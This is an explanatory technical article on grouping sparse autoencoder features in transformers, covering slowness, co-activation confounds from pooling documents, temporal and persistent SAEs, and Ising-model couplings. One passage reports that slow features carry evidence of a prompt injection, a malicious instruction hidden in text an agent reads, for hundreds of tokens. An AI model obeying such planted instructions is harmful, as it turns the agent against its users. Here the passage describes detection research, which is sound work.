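# Confounds in grouping transformer features by how they vary together across tokens

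## What it means to group features by how they vary across tokens

Grouping features by how they vary across tokens is an interpretability technique, a way of studying what a neural network computes by examining its internal numbers. A researcher runs a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, over a large body of text, records when each of many thousands of features (small internal components) is active, and looks for features whose activity rises and falls together. The researcher hopes that these features are parts of one larger representation. But two features can be active in the same places without being parts of one representation, for instance because both are useful in medical articles.

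### Tokens, activations and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A transformer passes this sequence through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has one vector for every token position, called the residual stream activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model common in this literature, that vector has 2,304 entries. Individual entries rarely correspond to a concept a person could name.

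A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite those vectors in a more readable form. It approximates the activation x(t) at token t as a sum:

x(t) ≈ b + f₁(t)d₁ + f₂(t)d₂ + … + fₘ(t)dₘ

Here b is a constant vector, and each pair of fⱼ and dⱼ is one feature. The number fⱼ(t) is the activation of feature j at token t. The vector dⱼ is its decoder direction, which the feature adds to the reconstruction when it fires (when fⱼ(t) is above zero). SAEs are trained to reconstruct accurately with few features firing. The SAEs trained in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) have 16,384 features each, with a budget of about 20 firing per token. Many papers call features "latents" or "atoms".

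A standard SAE encodes each token separately, so any pattern in a feature's activity along a text comes from the transformer's activations, which the model computes from everything earlier in the context.

### Why group features at all

A feature has one direction, but some of what a model represents needs more than one. The usual example is the days of the week, whose activations lie around a circle in calendar order and so need a plane. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports this circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It defines a representation as genuinely multidimensional if it is irreducible, meaning that no rotation and shift of its coordinates can split it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be reducible, if knowing one gives no information about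 the other. A code with a separate slot for each breed of dog is also reducible, because only one slot is in use at a time.

It is still unclear how much of the weekday circle the model uses. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found seven separate states arranged in a circle, with little between them. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the clock time in a sentence moved the weekday's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Whether the model uses the whole circle or only these seven states, representing their arrangement takes two dimensions, so a single direction captures only part of it.

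SAEs scatter such objects over many features, sometimes far more than the object has dimensions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures this on synthetic data, where the true subspaces are known. A 16-dimensional object took up about 32 dictionary entries when the SAE could fire 64 features per input, and about 647 when it could fire only 32. A four-dimensional object took up about eight in both cases. SAEs on real models also scatter objects, on a smaller scale. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B encode calendar years, and finds that some features fire once every ten years, tracking the final digit, while others carry the decade. Someone who inspected these features one at a time would have little reason to suspect that they formed a timeline.

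The aim is to recover a set of features whose decoder directions together span one low-dimensional space that represents one variable. We can call such a set a subspace group. A group can be easier to interpret than its individual features. For example, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found a feature in Gemma-2-2B for "some of" and another for "all of". Both fire on phrases whose meanings fall between the two, and the text moves from "many of" towards "almost all of" as the first feature weakens and the second strengthens.

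The same paper reports that most features fire independently and that clusters become fewer and smaller as the dictionary grows. It presents this as reassurance that features mostly stand alone. That reassurance is weaker than it looks, because a larger dictionary may also split one object into narrower features that seldom fire at the same token.

### The quantities

Write y(t) for the activation of one feature at token t. Its slowness is the average squared change from one token to the next, relative to the total variance:

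slowness = E[(y(t+1) − y(t))²] / Var(y)

Low values mean slow. The measure comes from slow feature analysis, a method that Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow feature analysis*, introduced for extracting slowly varying signals from a fast-changing input. Seabrook and Wiskott (2024), in *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?*, show how it relates to ordinary correlation. Shift and scale y so that it has mean 0 and variance 1, and expand the square:

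E[y(t+1)²] + E[y(t)²] − 2E[y(t)y(t+1)] = 1 + 1 − 2r₁ = 2(1 − r₁)

The term r₁ is the lag-one autocorrelation, the correlation between the signal and itself one token later. Replacing the squares with ones is valid only if the signal is stationary, meaning that its mean and variance are the same at every position.

Pure noise scores 2, and a signal that flips sign at every token scores 4. A rare feature that switches on at a fixed strength for runs of L tokens on average scores about 2/L, so runs of ten tokens give 0.2. A signal that is constant within each document but differs between documents scores exactly 0, as long as the jumps at document boundaries are excluded. No varying signal can be slower, so this measure would rate a label for the token's source document as a perfect feature.

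For pairs of features, the familiar measure is Pearson correlation: the covariance of the two activations divided by the product of their standard deviations. It uses the strength of firing as well as its timing. Other measures keep only the timing. The co-activation ratio compares how often features i and j fire on the same token with how often they would do so by chance:

ratio = P(i and j fire) / [P(i fires) × P(j fires)]

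A ratio of 1 means the features are independent. The logarithm of the ratio is the pointwise mutual information, which is 0 for independent features and negative for features that fire together less often than chance. Negative values can matter as much as positive ones, because features that cover different parts of one curved object (called tiling) rarely fire together.

Clarke and colleagues compare observed co-firing with the same chance level, but they build their clusters from Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens where both features fire divided by the number where at least one does. Jaccard similarity doesn't correct for chance co-firing, so two frequent features can score high even if they are unrelated.

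All of these depend on what counts as "together". Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, counted two features of Gemma-2-2B as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. They chose the long window to catch features that share a document, and the resulting clusters followed document type. With two clusters, one covered code and mathematics and the other covered English prose. With three, the prose split mainly into short messages and dialogue in one cluster and long scientific papers in the other. These are real regularities, but a cluster of thousands of features for "code and mathematics" is not a subspace group like the weekday plane.

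Another measure, the correlation between squared values, can detect a relationship that the Pearson correlation of the raw values misses. Suppose weekdays make up 1% of tokens, all seven are equally common, and each is represented as a point on a circle with coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), with (0, 0) for every other token. The two coordinates describe one object, yet their correlation is exactly zero because positive and negative products cancel around the circle. The correlation between their squares is about 0.33, because both squares are zero on most tokens and both tend to be above zero on weekday tokens.

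The energy of a signal is its squared length. For a single coordinate, this is the coordinate's square. For a candidate group of features, it is the squared length of the group's total contribution to the reconstruction at a given token. *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images* (Hyvärinen and Hoyer) looks for small subspaces such that the lengths of the projections onto them are as independent of one another as possible. The energies of coordinates within one subspace are free to correlate. *Topographic Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki, 2001) gives the simplest way this correlation arises. If two independent signals z₁ and z₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, are multiplied by the same random scale σ, the products σz₁ and σz₂ are uncorrelated, but their energies have covariance Var(σ²), which is positive whenever the scale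 varies.

In that derivation, σ does not have to belong to a single object, and could instead be the topic of the document. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured energy correlations between components of word vectors, on a scale where independent components score 1. A component for dishes scored 1.93 with one for beer, and 0.99 with one whose top words include "statesman" and "astronomer". Food and beer are associated, but they are not two coordinates of one variable, so the score alone is not enough to tell association from shared structure.

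### Slow features and grouped features

This literature often conflates the question of which individual features are slow with the question of which features belong in one group. Slowness is a property of one signal. Luo and colleagues, for example, track the activation's component along a feature's decoder direction after the feature fires, and plot how much of the initial rise above baseline remains after a given number of tokens. When they then trained SAEs to learn a timescale for every feature, most features were fast and a few were slow. These results describe individual features and don't show whether any of the slow ones are related to each other.

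How quickly two features change across tokens doesn't determine whether they belong in the same subspace group. One feature may stay active through a whole text because the text is in French, and another because it is a contract. Both change slowly, but they don't belong together. A feature for "Tuesday" may be active for only one token, which is about as fast as a feature can change, but it still belongs with the feature for "Wednesday".

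Looking for slow combinations of features does not avoid this problem. If two independent signals with variance 1 and slowness s₁ and s₂ are mixed with weights w₁ and w₂ whose squares add to 1, the mixture has slowness w₁²s₁ + w₂²s₂. When both signals score 0.1, every such mixture also scores 0.1. A search for slow directions may therefore return any blend of the French feature and the contract feature instead of separating them.

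### Where pooled covariance comes from

Researchers usually compute these statistics over tokens pooled from many documents. Pooling adds up two quite different kinds of dependence, and a short derivation separates them. Let x and y be the activations of two features at a token drawn at random from the pool, and let D be the document it comes from. Write m(D) and n(D) for the averages of x and y inside that document. Within a document, the average of the product is the covariance plus the product of the averages:

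E[xy | D] = Cov(x, y | D) + m(D)n(D)

Average this over documents, weighting each by its number of tokens, and subtract E[x]E[y], which equals E[m(D)]E[n(D)]. What remains is

Cov(x, y) = E[Cov(x, y | D)] + Cov(m(D), n(D))

The pooled covariance of two features, x and y, is their average within-document covariance plus the covariance of their document means. The within-document term measures whether the features move together from token to token inside a text. The between-document term measures only whether texts with a lot of x also have a lot of y. Topic, language and formatting are nearly constant within a text, so they contribute mainly to the between-document term.

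That term can account for the whole effect. Suppose 10% of documents are medical, all documents are the same length, and two features each fire with probability 0.3 per token in medical documents and 0.01 elsewhere. Within any document, the features fire independently of each other, and each fires independently from one token to the next. One might respond to drug names and the other to body parts.

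Pooled over all tokens, each feature fires with probability 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.039. Both fire on the same token with probability 0.1 × 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00909. If they were independent over the pooled tokens, that probability would be 0.039² = 0.00152, so the co-activation ratio is about 6. The covariance is 0.00909 − 0.00152 = 0.00757, and dividing by the variance, 0.039 × 0.961, gives a correlation of 0.20. The between-document term is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.3 − 0.01)², which is also 0.00757, so the within-document term is zero.

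| | All tokens pooled | Inside a medical document | Inside any other document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature fires | 0.039 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Both fire | 0.0091 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Co-activation ratio | 6.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pointwise mutual information (natural log) | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| Slowness of each feature | 1.6 | 2 | 2 |

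The measures fail in different ways. If medical documents were 1% of the corpus instead of 10%, the ratio would stay at 6 but the correlation would drop to 0.07. Researchers would then miss the pair if they set a threshold on correlation instead of the ratio. Jaccard similarity is higher inside medical documents, where the features are independent, than in the pooled corpus, where they are dependent.

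The same confound affects slowness. Each feature is pure noise within a document and should score 2, but pooling documents lowers its score to 1.6. The effect is larger for a group, because summing features that share only a topic partly averages out their random firing but not the topic. The sum of twenty features like these two has a slowness of about 0.33. It looks like a smooth, persistent signal, although within a document no feature's activation depends on its activation at the previous token.

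Luo and colleagues found evidence that real features carry some of this document-level persistence. When they spliced together sentences from different documents, which keeps each sentence intact but destroys the larger context, the signal along a feature's direction faded faster after the feature fired than it did in natural text.

Splitting covariance into within-document and between-document terms separates it by timescale, not by cause, so the split doesn't cleanly separate real structure from confounds. If a document changes topic halfway through, topic contributes to the within-document term. If a model has a true multidimensional object that matters only in medical texts, part of the covariance among the object's features is between documents, and subtracting the document mean removes it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues draw a distinction by cause, which no covariance formula provides by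 itself: structural co-activation comes from features that encode the same object, and correlational co-occurrence comes from concepts that appear in the same texts.

Researchers have responded in three ways. Some rely on slow co-variation. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue that meaning changes gradually along a text while syntax changes quickly, so steadiness over neighbouring tokens is a sign of meaning. Others try to correct co-activation first. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues fit a statistical model meant to remove the effects of firing rates and indirect dependence before they look for groups. A third approach groups features by direction, without using the firing record in the grouping step. Engels and colleagues cluster features with similar decoder directions, and *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts decoder directions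 into sets that each span a low-dimensional subspace.

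## The case for grouping features that change slowly together

The idea that slow change reveals structure comes from models of vision. When a car drives past a camera, the brightness of each pixel changes from frame to frame, but the object in view stays the same. Földiák (1991), in *Learning invariance from transformation sequences*, based a learning rule on this contrast. He trained a small network on bars that swept across a grid, one orientation at a time. Each output unit strengthened its connections to the active inputs in proportion to a running average of its own recent activity. A unit that had just responded to a vertical bar in one position still had a high average when the bar reached the next, so it learned to respond there too. After training, the output units responded to a bar's orientation wherever the bar was on the grid.

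Wiskott and Sejnowski's slow feature analysis replaced the running average with an explicit objective, which is to make each output change as slowly as possible while keeping its variance at 1 and its correlation with the other outputs at zero. The variance constraint rules out a useless constant output.

Slowness can also identify groups through the energy defined in the previous section, because a group's energy can change slowly even when its coordinates change quickly. When a striped pattern drifts past two filters a quarter of a cycle apart, their responses are a cos φ and a sin φ, where a is the contrast and φ is the position of the stripes. If φ advances by 60 degrees per frame, each response has a slowness of about 2(1 − cos 60°) = 1. At 90 degrees it is 2, the same as pure noise. But the energy of the pair is a²cos²φ + a²sin²φ = a², which changes only when the contrast does.

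Kayser, Einhäuser and colleagues (2001), in *Extracting slow subspaces from natural videos leads to complex cells*, trained small groups of filters on video from a camera on a cat's head, adjusting them so that each group's energy changed slowly. The resulting groups responded to a pattern regardless of its exact position, much as complex cells in the visual cortex do. *Bubbles* (Hyvärinen, Hurri and Väyrynen, 2003) connected this slowness to energy correlations. In natural video, activity comes in bursts that spread over related filters and successive moments. In these models, slowness helps determine which filters are grouped together.

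### From video to text

The argument carries over if a language model represents variables that stay relevant for many tokens while their values change. Suppose a model reading a travel diary tracks the current day at every token, using one SAE feature for each day of the week. No two of these features fire together, so a search for co-firing features would miss them. Their combined energy, however, would stay steady for the whole diary. Without the Wednesday feature, it would drop to zero every Wednesday. Selecting for steady energy would therefore favour the complete set of seven over any part of it. It would not exclude unrelated features, because adding one that is constant throughout the diary leaves the energy just as steady.

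*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect SAEs to break objects up in this way. It proves that if activations lie on a smooth curved surface with at least as many dimensions as the number of features the SAE can fire at once, an accurate SAE must switch between different sets of features even among neighbouring points. Two nearby values of one variable can then have quite different codes. If a text moves gradually through those values, the order of the tokens holds information about which features are neighbours, and statistics computed one token at a time discard it.

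Lubana and colleagues also show that the usual SAE training objective, interpreted as Bayesian inference, assumes that the features at one token are independent of those at every other token. This assumption poorly describes a transformer, which builds each activation from its context. Three recent methods change the assumption in different ways.

### Temporal SAEs

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla and colleagues criticize ordinary SAEs because many of their features respond to particular tokens instead of meanings. They list more than fifty features in one public SAE that respond to the word "the".

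Their model of language has high-level variables, such as subject matter and intent, and low-level variables, such as a word's grammatical gender. They assume that the high-level variables are roughly constant within a sequence, and that these variables alone are enough to reconstruct each activation approximately. To match this, they designate the first 20% of the SAE's features as high-level and the other 80% as low-level. The loss has three parts:

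loss = ‖x(t) − x̂_high(t)‖² + ‖x(t) − x̂_all(t)‖² + αC

x̂_high is the reconstruction from the high-level features alone, and x̂_all is the one from all features. This nesting trains the high-level features to reconstruct as much as possible and leaves the remainder to the other features. C is the contrastive loss, and its weight α is 1 in the main experiments.

To compute C, the researchers load a batch of N pairs of adjacent tokens. Let zᵢ(t) be the high-level activations at the later token of pair i, and let s be cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors with no active feature in common. Half of C is the average over all pairs of

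−log [ exp s(zᵢ(t), zᵢ(t−1)) / Σⱼ exp s(zᵢ(t), zⱼ(t−1)) ]

The other half swaps the roles of the earlier and later tokens. The loss is low when a token's high-level code is more similar to the previous token's code than to codes from other pairs, which mostly come from other texts. The comparison with other pairs prevents the trivial solution in which high-level features never change. It also means anything that distinguishes one text from another lowers the loss, whether meaning, language or formatting.

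When the imaginary diary moves from Monday to Tuesday, one weekday feature switches off and another switches on. The group's energy stays the same, but the cosine similarity between successive codes falls. Kayser and colleagues' objective, from the vision work, would not penalise this change, but the contrastive loss does, so it favours features that individually stay on.

Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. To see what the features represent, they took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and trained simple classifiers called probes on the SAE activations to predict the question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did considerably better than standard SAEs on subject and question identity, and about as well on part of speech. The result for question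 identity is a success by the method's own standard, but any signal that is constant within a question would also improve it. The split between meaning and syntax is also less clean than the design suggests, because probes found syntactic information about equally in both groups of features.

The researchers then measured smoothness. For each feature that fires in a sequence, they took its largest jump between adjacent tokens, divided by the change in the model's activation at that step, and averaged over features. A lower score means smoother features.

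| SAE | Pythia, high-level | Pythia, low-level | Gemma, high-level | Gemma, low-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Matryoshka | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The Matryoshka SAE is the natural comparison because it has nested groups of the same sizes as the Temporal SAE but no contrastive loss. The Temporal SAE's features are barely smoother when averaged over the whole dictionary (0.12 for both on Pythia, and 0.13 against 0.14 on Gemma). The contrastive loss mainly sorts smooth features into one group and jumpy features into the other.

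Unlike the slowness measure in the previous section, this score does not divide by the feature's own variance, so a feature with weak activations can score well even if it flickers constantly. On Gemma, Bhalla and colleagues also report ratios of high-frequency to low-frequency power, which don't depend on a feature's scale. With a Fourier transform, the Temporal SAE's high-level and low-level groups score 0.75 and 0.91, but the Matryoshka groups score almost the same, 0.77 and 0.89. With a wavelet transform, the Temporal SAE's groups separate much more clearly, at 3.85 and 13.96, against 7.94 and 9.17 for the Matryoshka groups. The sorting is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the measure.

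The steering results are perhaps the most practical evidence. Steering means raising a feature's activation while the model writes, to see whether the text changes accordingly. Across 30 features of Gemma-2-2B, a grading model scored whether the intended concept appeared and whether the text made sense. Temporal SAEs offered a better trade-off between the two than Matryoshka SAEs. At high strengths, a medical feature from the Temporal SAE still produced a readable case report, while its Matryoshka counterpart produced a string of repeated digits. But judging by their index numbers, at least seven of the steered features lie outside the first 20% of the dictionary. The experiment therefore compares whole SAEs, and we can't attribute all of the benefit to the slow group.

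### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues don't designate any features as slow. They split each activation into a part that the context predicts and a part that is new:

x(t) ≈ D z_pred(t) + D z_novel(t)

Both parts use the same dictionary of directions, D. A small attention module, the component that transformers use to combine information from different positions, computes z_pred from the earlier activations, weighting them by their relevance to the current one. An ordinary sparse encoder then computes z_novel from what the prediction leaves unexplained. Training penalises only the total reconstruction error and the density of the novel code, so the predicted code can have many active features and can correlate freely across tokens. The method still assumes that the novel code is independent over time, which the researchers acknowledge may be wrong.

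This objective has no explicit term for slowness, so it is informative that the predicted code turned out slow. The researchers split the activations of Gemma-2-2B along the text into a slow (low-frequency) half and a fast (high-frequency) half with equal energy. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predicted code scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half, while the novel code scored 0.19 with the slow half and 0.75 with the fast half. Standard SAEs also leaned towards the fast half, scoring 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow half and 0.54 with the fast half.

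The predicted code tracks more than the overall topic. In 50 synthetic stories with marked event boundaries, tokens from the same event had much more similar predicted codes than tokens from different events. In chat transcripts, the predicted codes separated the user's words from the assistant's and changed smoothly from early tokens to late ones. Position in the text may account for some of that smoothness.

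The most relevant experiment for grouping used text whose structure existed only in the context. Ordinary words such as "apple" and "car" were assigned to the nodes of a small graph, and the model received the list of words visited by a 500-step random walk along its edges. Given enough of the walk, Gemma-2-2B predicts words that are neighbours in the graph. Reduced to two dimensions, the predicted codes clearly showed the graph's layout, while standard SAE codes showed it only in part. Replacing the final token's representation with that of another node changed the model's predictions in the expected way for four of the nine nodes, and no other code allowed such edits. This is evidence that a method built around context can preserve a multidimensional object that an ordinary SAE breaks up.

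On web text, the predicted part supplied about 80% of the reconstruction's length but, taken alone, explained only 17% of the variance, against 66% for the novel part. This could happen if much of the predicted part were a nearly constant offset. The balance also depends on depth, and at layer 26 of a Llama model, about 81% of the way through, the novel part dominated. The researchers suggest that late layers discard context they no longer need for predicting the next token.

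### Persistent SAEs

Luo and colleagues let training decide how slow each feature should be. Their Persistent SAE first computes sparse activations a(t) in the usual way, and then gives every feature a state that carries over from one token to the next:

hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t−1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)

The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states h instead of from a. The SAE learns a coefficient λⱼ between 0 and 0.999 for each feature, using reconstruction error alone. A feature with λⱼ = 0 has no memory, and as λⱼ increases, the state becomes a running average over a longer stretch of text. The formula for this average is nearly the same as Földiák's.

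The learned timescales vary widely, but most are very short. For Pythia-160M, the median λ is about 0.13, and 95% of features are below roughly 0.44. A state with λ = 0.44 loses more than half its value in one token. The slowest of the paper's example features for Gemma-2-2B responds to cosmology and has λ = 0.918, which gives a half-life of about eight tokens. The distributions of λ barely changed with different starting values or longer training sequences. Larger models tended to have slower features, with the median λ rising from 0.125 for Pythia-160M to 0.338 for Pythia-12B.

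Even so, the slow features carry a lot of information about subject matter. Luo and colleagues joined segments of MMLU questions from different subjects and trained probes to tell which subject each token came from. They scored the probes by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Gemma, the slowest 1% of features reached 0.80, a random 1% reached 0.56, and the whole dictionary reached 0.83. Another experiment tested prompt injection, in which a malicious instruction is hidden in text that an AI agent reads. The slow features still carried evidence of the injection up to 350 tokens after the instruction ended. A state with λ = 0.918 would have decayed to almost nothing by then, so any feature that still carried the signal must have fired again. The lasting information is in the transformer's activations, and the SAE's running average makes it easier to read.

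The averaging also produces the smoothness. On the jump measure described above, the states of the slowest 1% of features score 0.047 on Pythia and 0.034 on Gemma, far smoother than any ordinary SAE. The same features' token-by-token activations score 0.206 and 0.263, rougher than an ordinary SAE's 0.13 to 0.15. These "slow" features activate in bursts, and only the average of those bursts is steady. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the states are smooth partly by construction.

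*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports the same pattern in ordinary SAEs, where conceptual features commonly fire at scattered positions across a context. This counts against the assumption that meaning should look similar at adjacent tokens. The paper's method avoids this assumption by training an SAE on the average activation over a whole span of text. A researcher looking for conceptual features by slowness therefore has to choose a window, and the results may depend on that choice.

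### Slow features are not yet a group

All three methods select slow features or separate out a slow part of the activation, but none shows that the slow features form one subspace. In the Temporal SAE for Gemma, the high-level group has about 3,300 features, while the activations have 2,304 dimensions. The group as a whole is therefore not a low-dimensional object, though it may contain smaller objects that are. The slowest 1% of a Persistent SAE is a smaller set, at 164 features, but the examples on Gemma include cosmology, ethnic conflict, alpine microbes and self-acceptance, which nobody would expect to be coordinates of one variable.

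The graph experiment comes closest, because it recovers a two-dimensional layout. However, the researchers built the text so that position in the graph was almost the only thing that varied, and they found the plane using principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, rather than by selecting for slowness. The language-model methods use the preference for slow signals from vision research, but not the step that formed the groups, which was optimising the energy of many small subspaces. The strongest version of the case therefore remains largely untested on language models.

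### A disagreement over replication

Results also conflict on whether the Temporal SAE's high-level features are reliably smoother. Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs on the same layers of the same two models and applied the same measure. They got the original result on Gemma and the opposite result on Pythia.

| Smoothness of Temporal SAE features (lower is smoother) | High-level | Low-level |
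|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, Bhalla and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-160M, Luo and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Bhalla and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Luo and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 |

A clerical error is a plausible explanation. Swapping the later paper's two Pythia numbers would bring them close to the original ones. The same paper's appendix also describes the high-level features as smooth by design, which is hard to reconcile with a score worse than every baseline.

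The training set-ups also differ. The original formula weights the two reconstruction terms equally, whereas Luo and colleagues used 0.2 for the high-level group and 0.8 for the other. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which reimplements the method as a baseline, uses the same proportions as Luo and colleagues. The difference in weights is unlikely to explain the reversal, because a lower weight on high-level reconstruction should let the contrastive loss dominate and make the high-level features smoother. Bhalla and colleagues have released their trained SAEs, and rescoring them with both groups' code would be an easy way to find the cause.

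Luo and colleagues also found, independently of those two numbers, that the persistence of the transformer's activation along a feature's direction did not clearly separate the high-level group from the low-level one. Smoothness measures the SAE's output and persistence measures the transformer's activations, so a feature can score well on one and badly on the other. The contrastive loss may have trained the encoder to produce steady outputs without finding the directions along which the transformer's activations persist longest.

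## The case for correcting co-activation first, or grouping by direction instead

There are two main alternatives to slowness. One is to correct co-activation for shared causes before looking for groups. The other is to group features by decoder direction and use the firing record only to check the result.

### Removing indirect dependence

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues object that covariance mixes direct and indirect dependence. Two features may be correlated because a third feature, or an unobserved variable such as topic, drives both. The standard statistical remedy is to check whether the two still depend on each other when all the other features are held fixed. If the variables are jointly Gaussian, a zero entry in the inverse covariance matrix means that the two are independent given the rest. SAE activations are far from Gaussian, since most are exactly zero and none is negative. The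 researchers therefore record only whether each feature fires and fit an Ising model to this binary data.

Let sᵢ be +1 if feature i fires at a token and −1 if it doesn't. The model gives each pattern of firing, s, the probability

p(s) ∝ exp( Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ )

The field hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires overall, so a feature that is active almost everywhere gets a large field instead of strong links to every other feature. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct dependence that remains between features i and j. With all other features fixed, the odds that i fires are e^(4Jᵢⱼ) times as high when j fires as when it doesn't, so a coupling of zero means the two are independent given the rest.

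The medical example from the first section shows the intended effect, because only the type of document links its drug-name and body-part features. An Ising model of just those two features has a coupling of 0.56 between them, which means the odds of one firing are about 9.5 times higher when the other fires. Suppose the SAE also has a feature that fires on every token of a medical document and nowhere else. Adding it to the model reduces the coupling between drug names and body parts to exactly zero, and the medical feature has a coupling of about 0.94 with each of them.

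### Capture, tiling and dilution

The sign of a coupling depends on how the SAE has divided up the object. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues distinguish three regimes.

| Regime | Features that fire on the object | Size of the group | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The same few every time | About the dimension of the object's subspace | Mostly positive |
| Tiling | A different one, or a different few, in each region | Much larger | Mostly negative |
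| Dilution | Overlapping subsets, with much redundancy | Much larger | Mixed |

If two features help to reconstruct every point on a circle, one firing makes the other more likely, but if they cover different arcs, one firing makes the other very unlikely. The researchers therefore group features by the absolute values of their couplings.

They tested this on synthetic data containing 48 objects, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, with four present in each sample. Capture was best when the SAE could fire about four features. When it could fire more, it used redundant features, but the couplings still sorted features by object, most clearly when the limit was about 8 to 16. The experiment shows that couplings can find groups, but it does not test the correction for shared causes, because they chose the four objects uniformly at random for each sample. No two objects tended to appear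 in the same contexts, so there was no correlational co-occurrence to remove.

On Llama-3.1-8B, reconstructing each object took far more SAE features than its subspace has dimensions, which the researchers interpret as dilution. This complicates the method because, by their analysis, capture and tiling produce well-defined clusters of couplings but dilution does not. They therefore also check that a few principal components account for most of a group's activity. The full procedure recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias and, unexpectedly, one for measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. They offer this last group as a hypothesis, and it especially needs a control for document type because it is tied to one kind of text.

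### Five measures on nine features

To choose among measures, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues took three objects (colours, days of the week and temperature) and used labelled data to pick the top three features for each. They computed five measures for every pair of features: cosine similarity between decoder directions, conditional co-activation (the probability that one feature fires given that the other does), Pearson correlation, pointwise mutual information and Ising couplings. A good measure should produce three blocks, with high values within each object and low values between objects. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation gave the clearest blocks, while decoder cosine and Pearson correlation did not show them. The researchers judged this from plots, without a numerical score, and did not say how well pointwise mutual information performed.

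The test is small, with nine features making only 36 pairs, nine of them within an object, but the choice of objects is a bigger problem. Colours, weekdays and temperatures tend to appear in different sentences, so a method that only grouped features by subject would produce the same blocks. Conditional co-activation did about as well as the Ising model without correcting for shared causes, so the comparison gives no evidence that the correction was needed. Weekdays and months would be a harder test, because they often appear in the same texts but have separate circles.

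The test also provides little evidence about tiling. Conditional co-activation is high only for features that fire together, so the clear blocks suggest that the features within each object overlapped.

Decoder cosine may have been at a disadvantage because of how the researchers selected each object's features. After choosing a feature, their procedure removes the direction already covered and then chooses the feature that best explains the remainder, which favours features that point in different directions. If they used the same procedure here, as their description suggests, it partly caused the low cosines within each object.

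### Shared causes that no feature records

An Ising model can condition only on the features in the data. If no feature marks medical documents, the coupling of 0.56 between drug names and body parts remains. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), which studies how to combine verdicts from several AI judges, gives a more general result. If yes-or-no variables are independent except for hidden Gaussian factors that influence them all, their distribution is, to second order, an Ising model. With a single factor, the coupling between two variables is the product of the factor's effects on each. If the factor pushes every variable the same way, all the couplings are positive, which is also the sign of capture.

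Some of the thousands of other features in a real SAE carry information about the topic. But the Ising model treats each token separately, so these features help control for the topic only if their firing at that token reveals it. Suppose there are twenty medical features, each firing on 3% of tokens in medical documents and 0.1% elsewhere. For any pair, the other eighteen are all silent on 58% of medical tokens. Among all tokens where those eighteen are silent, the odds that one of the pair fires are 7.5 times as high when the other fires, compared with 6.2 times over the whole corpus when the other features are ignored. Conditioning on the other features therefore does not weaken the spurious link on tokens where they are silent.

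Conditioning can also remove real structure. Under capture, a group's features fire together because the object is present, which makes its presence a shared cause, like a topic. If the SAE has another feature for "some weekday is mentioned", conditioning on it would weaken the couplings among the weekday coordinates, just as conditioning on the medical feature removed the link between drugs and body parts. Tiling is less vulnerable because features for Tuesday and Wednesday still exclude each other when we know that a weekday is present.

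### Clustering by decoder direction

A subspace group is a set of directions, so comparing feature directions is a natural way to find it. Engels and colleagues assume that different objects occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, and that an SAE with enough features will cover each object with many directions. Neighbouring directions within an object should then have high cosine similarity. If eight features are evenly spaced around a circle, the cosine between neighbours is 0.71, and linking neighbours recovers the whole set. With only four features, the cosine is zero and the method finds nothing.

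Some theory supports the assumption of many directions. Reconstructing a point at distance 1 from the origin, halfway between two perpendicular features, takes an activation of 0.71 from each, for a total of 1.41, whereas a feature pointing straight at it needs only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi generalise this argument in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proving that when training penalises the sum of activations, adding such in-between directions lowers the loss even if the existing features already span the subspace. The proof does not cover SAEs that cap the number of active features instead.

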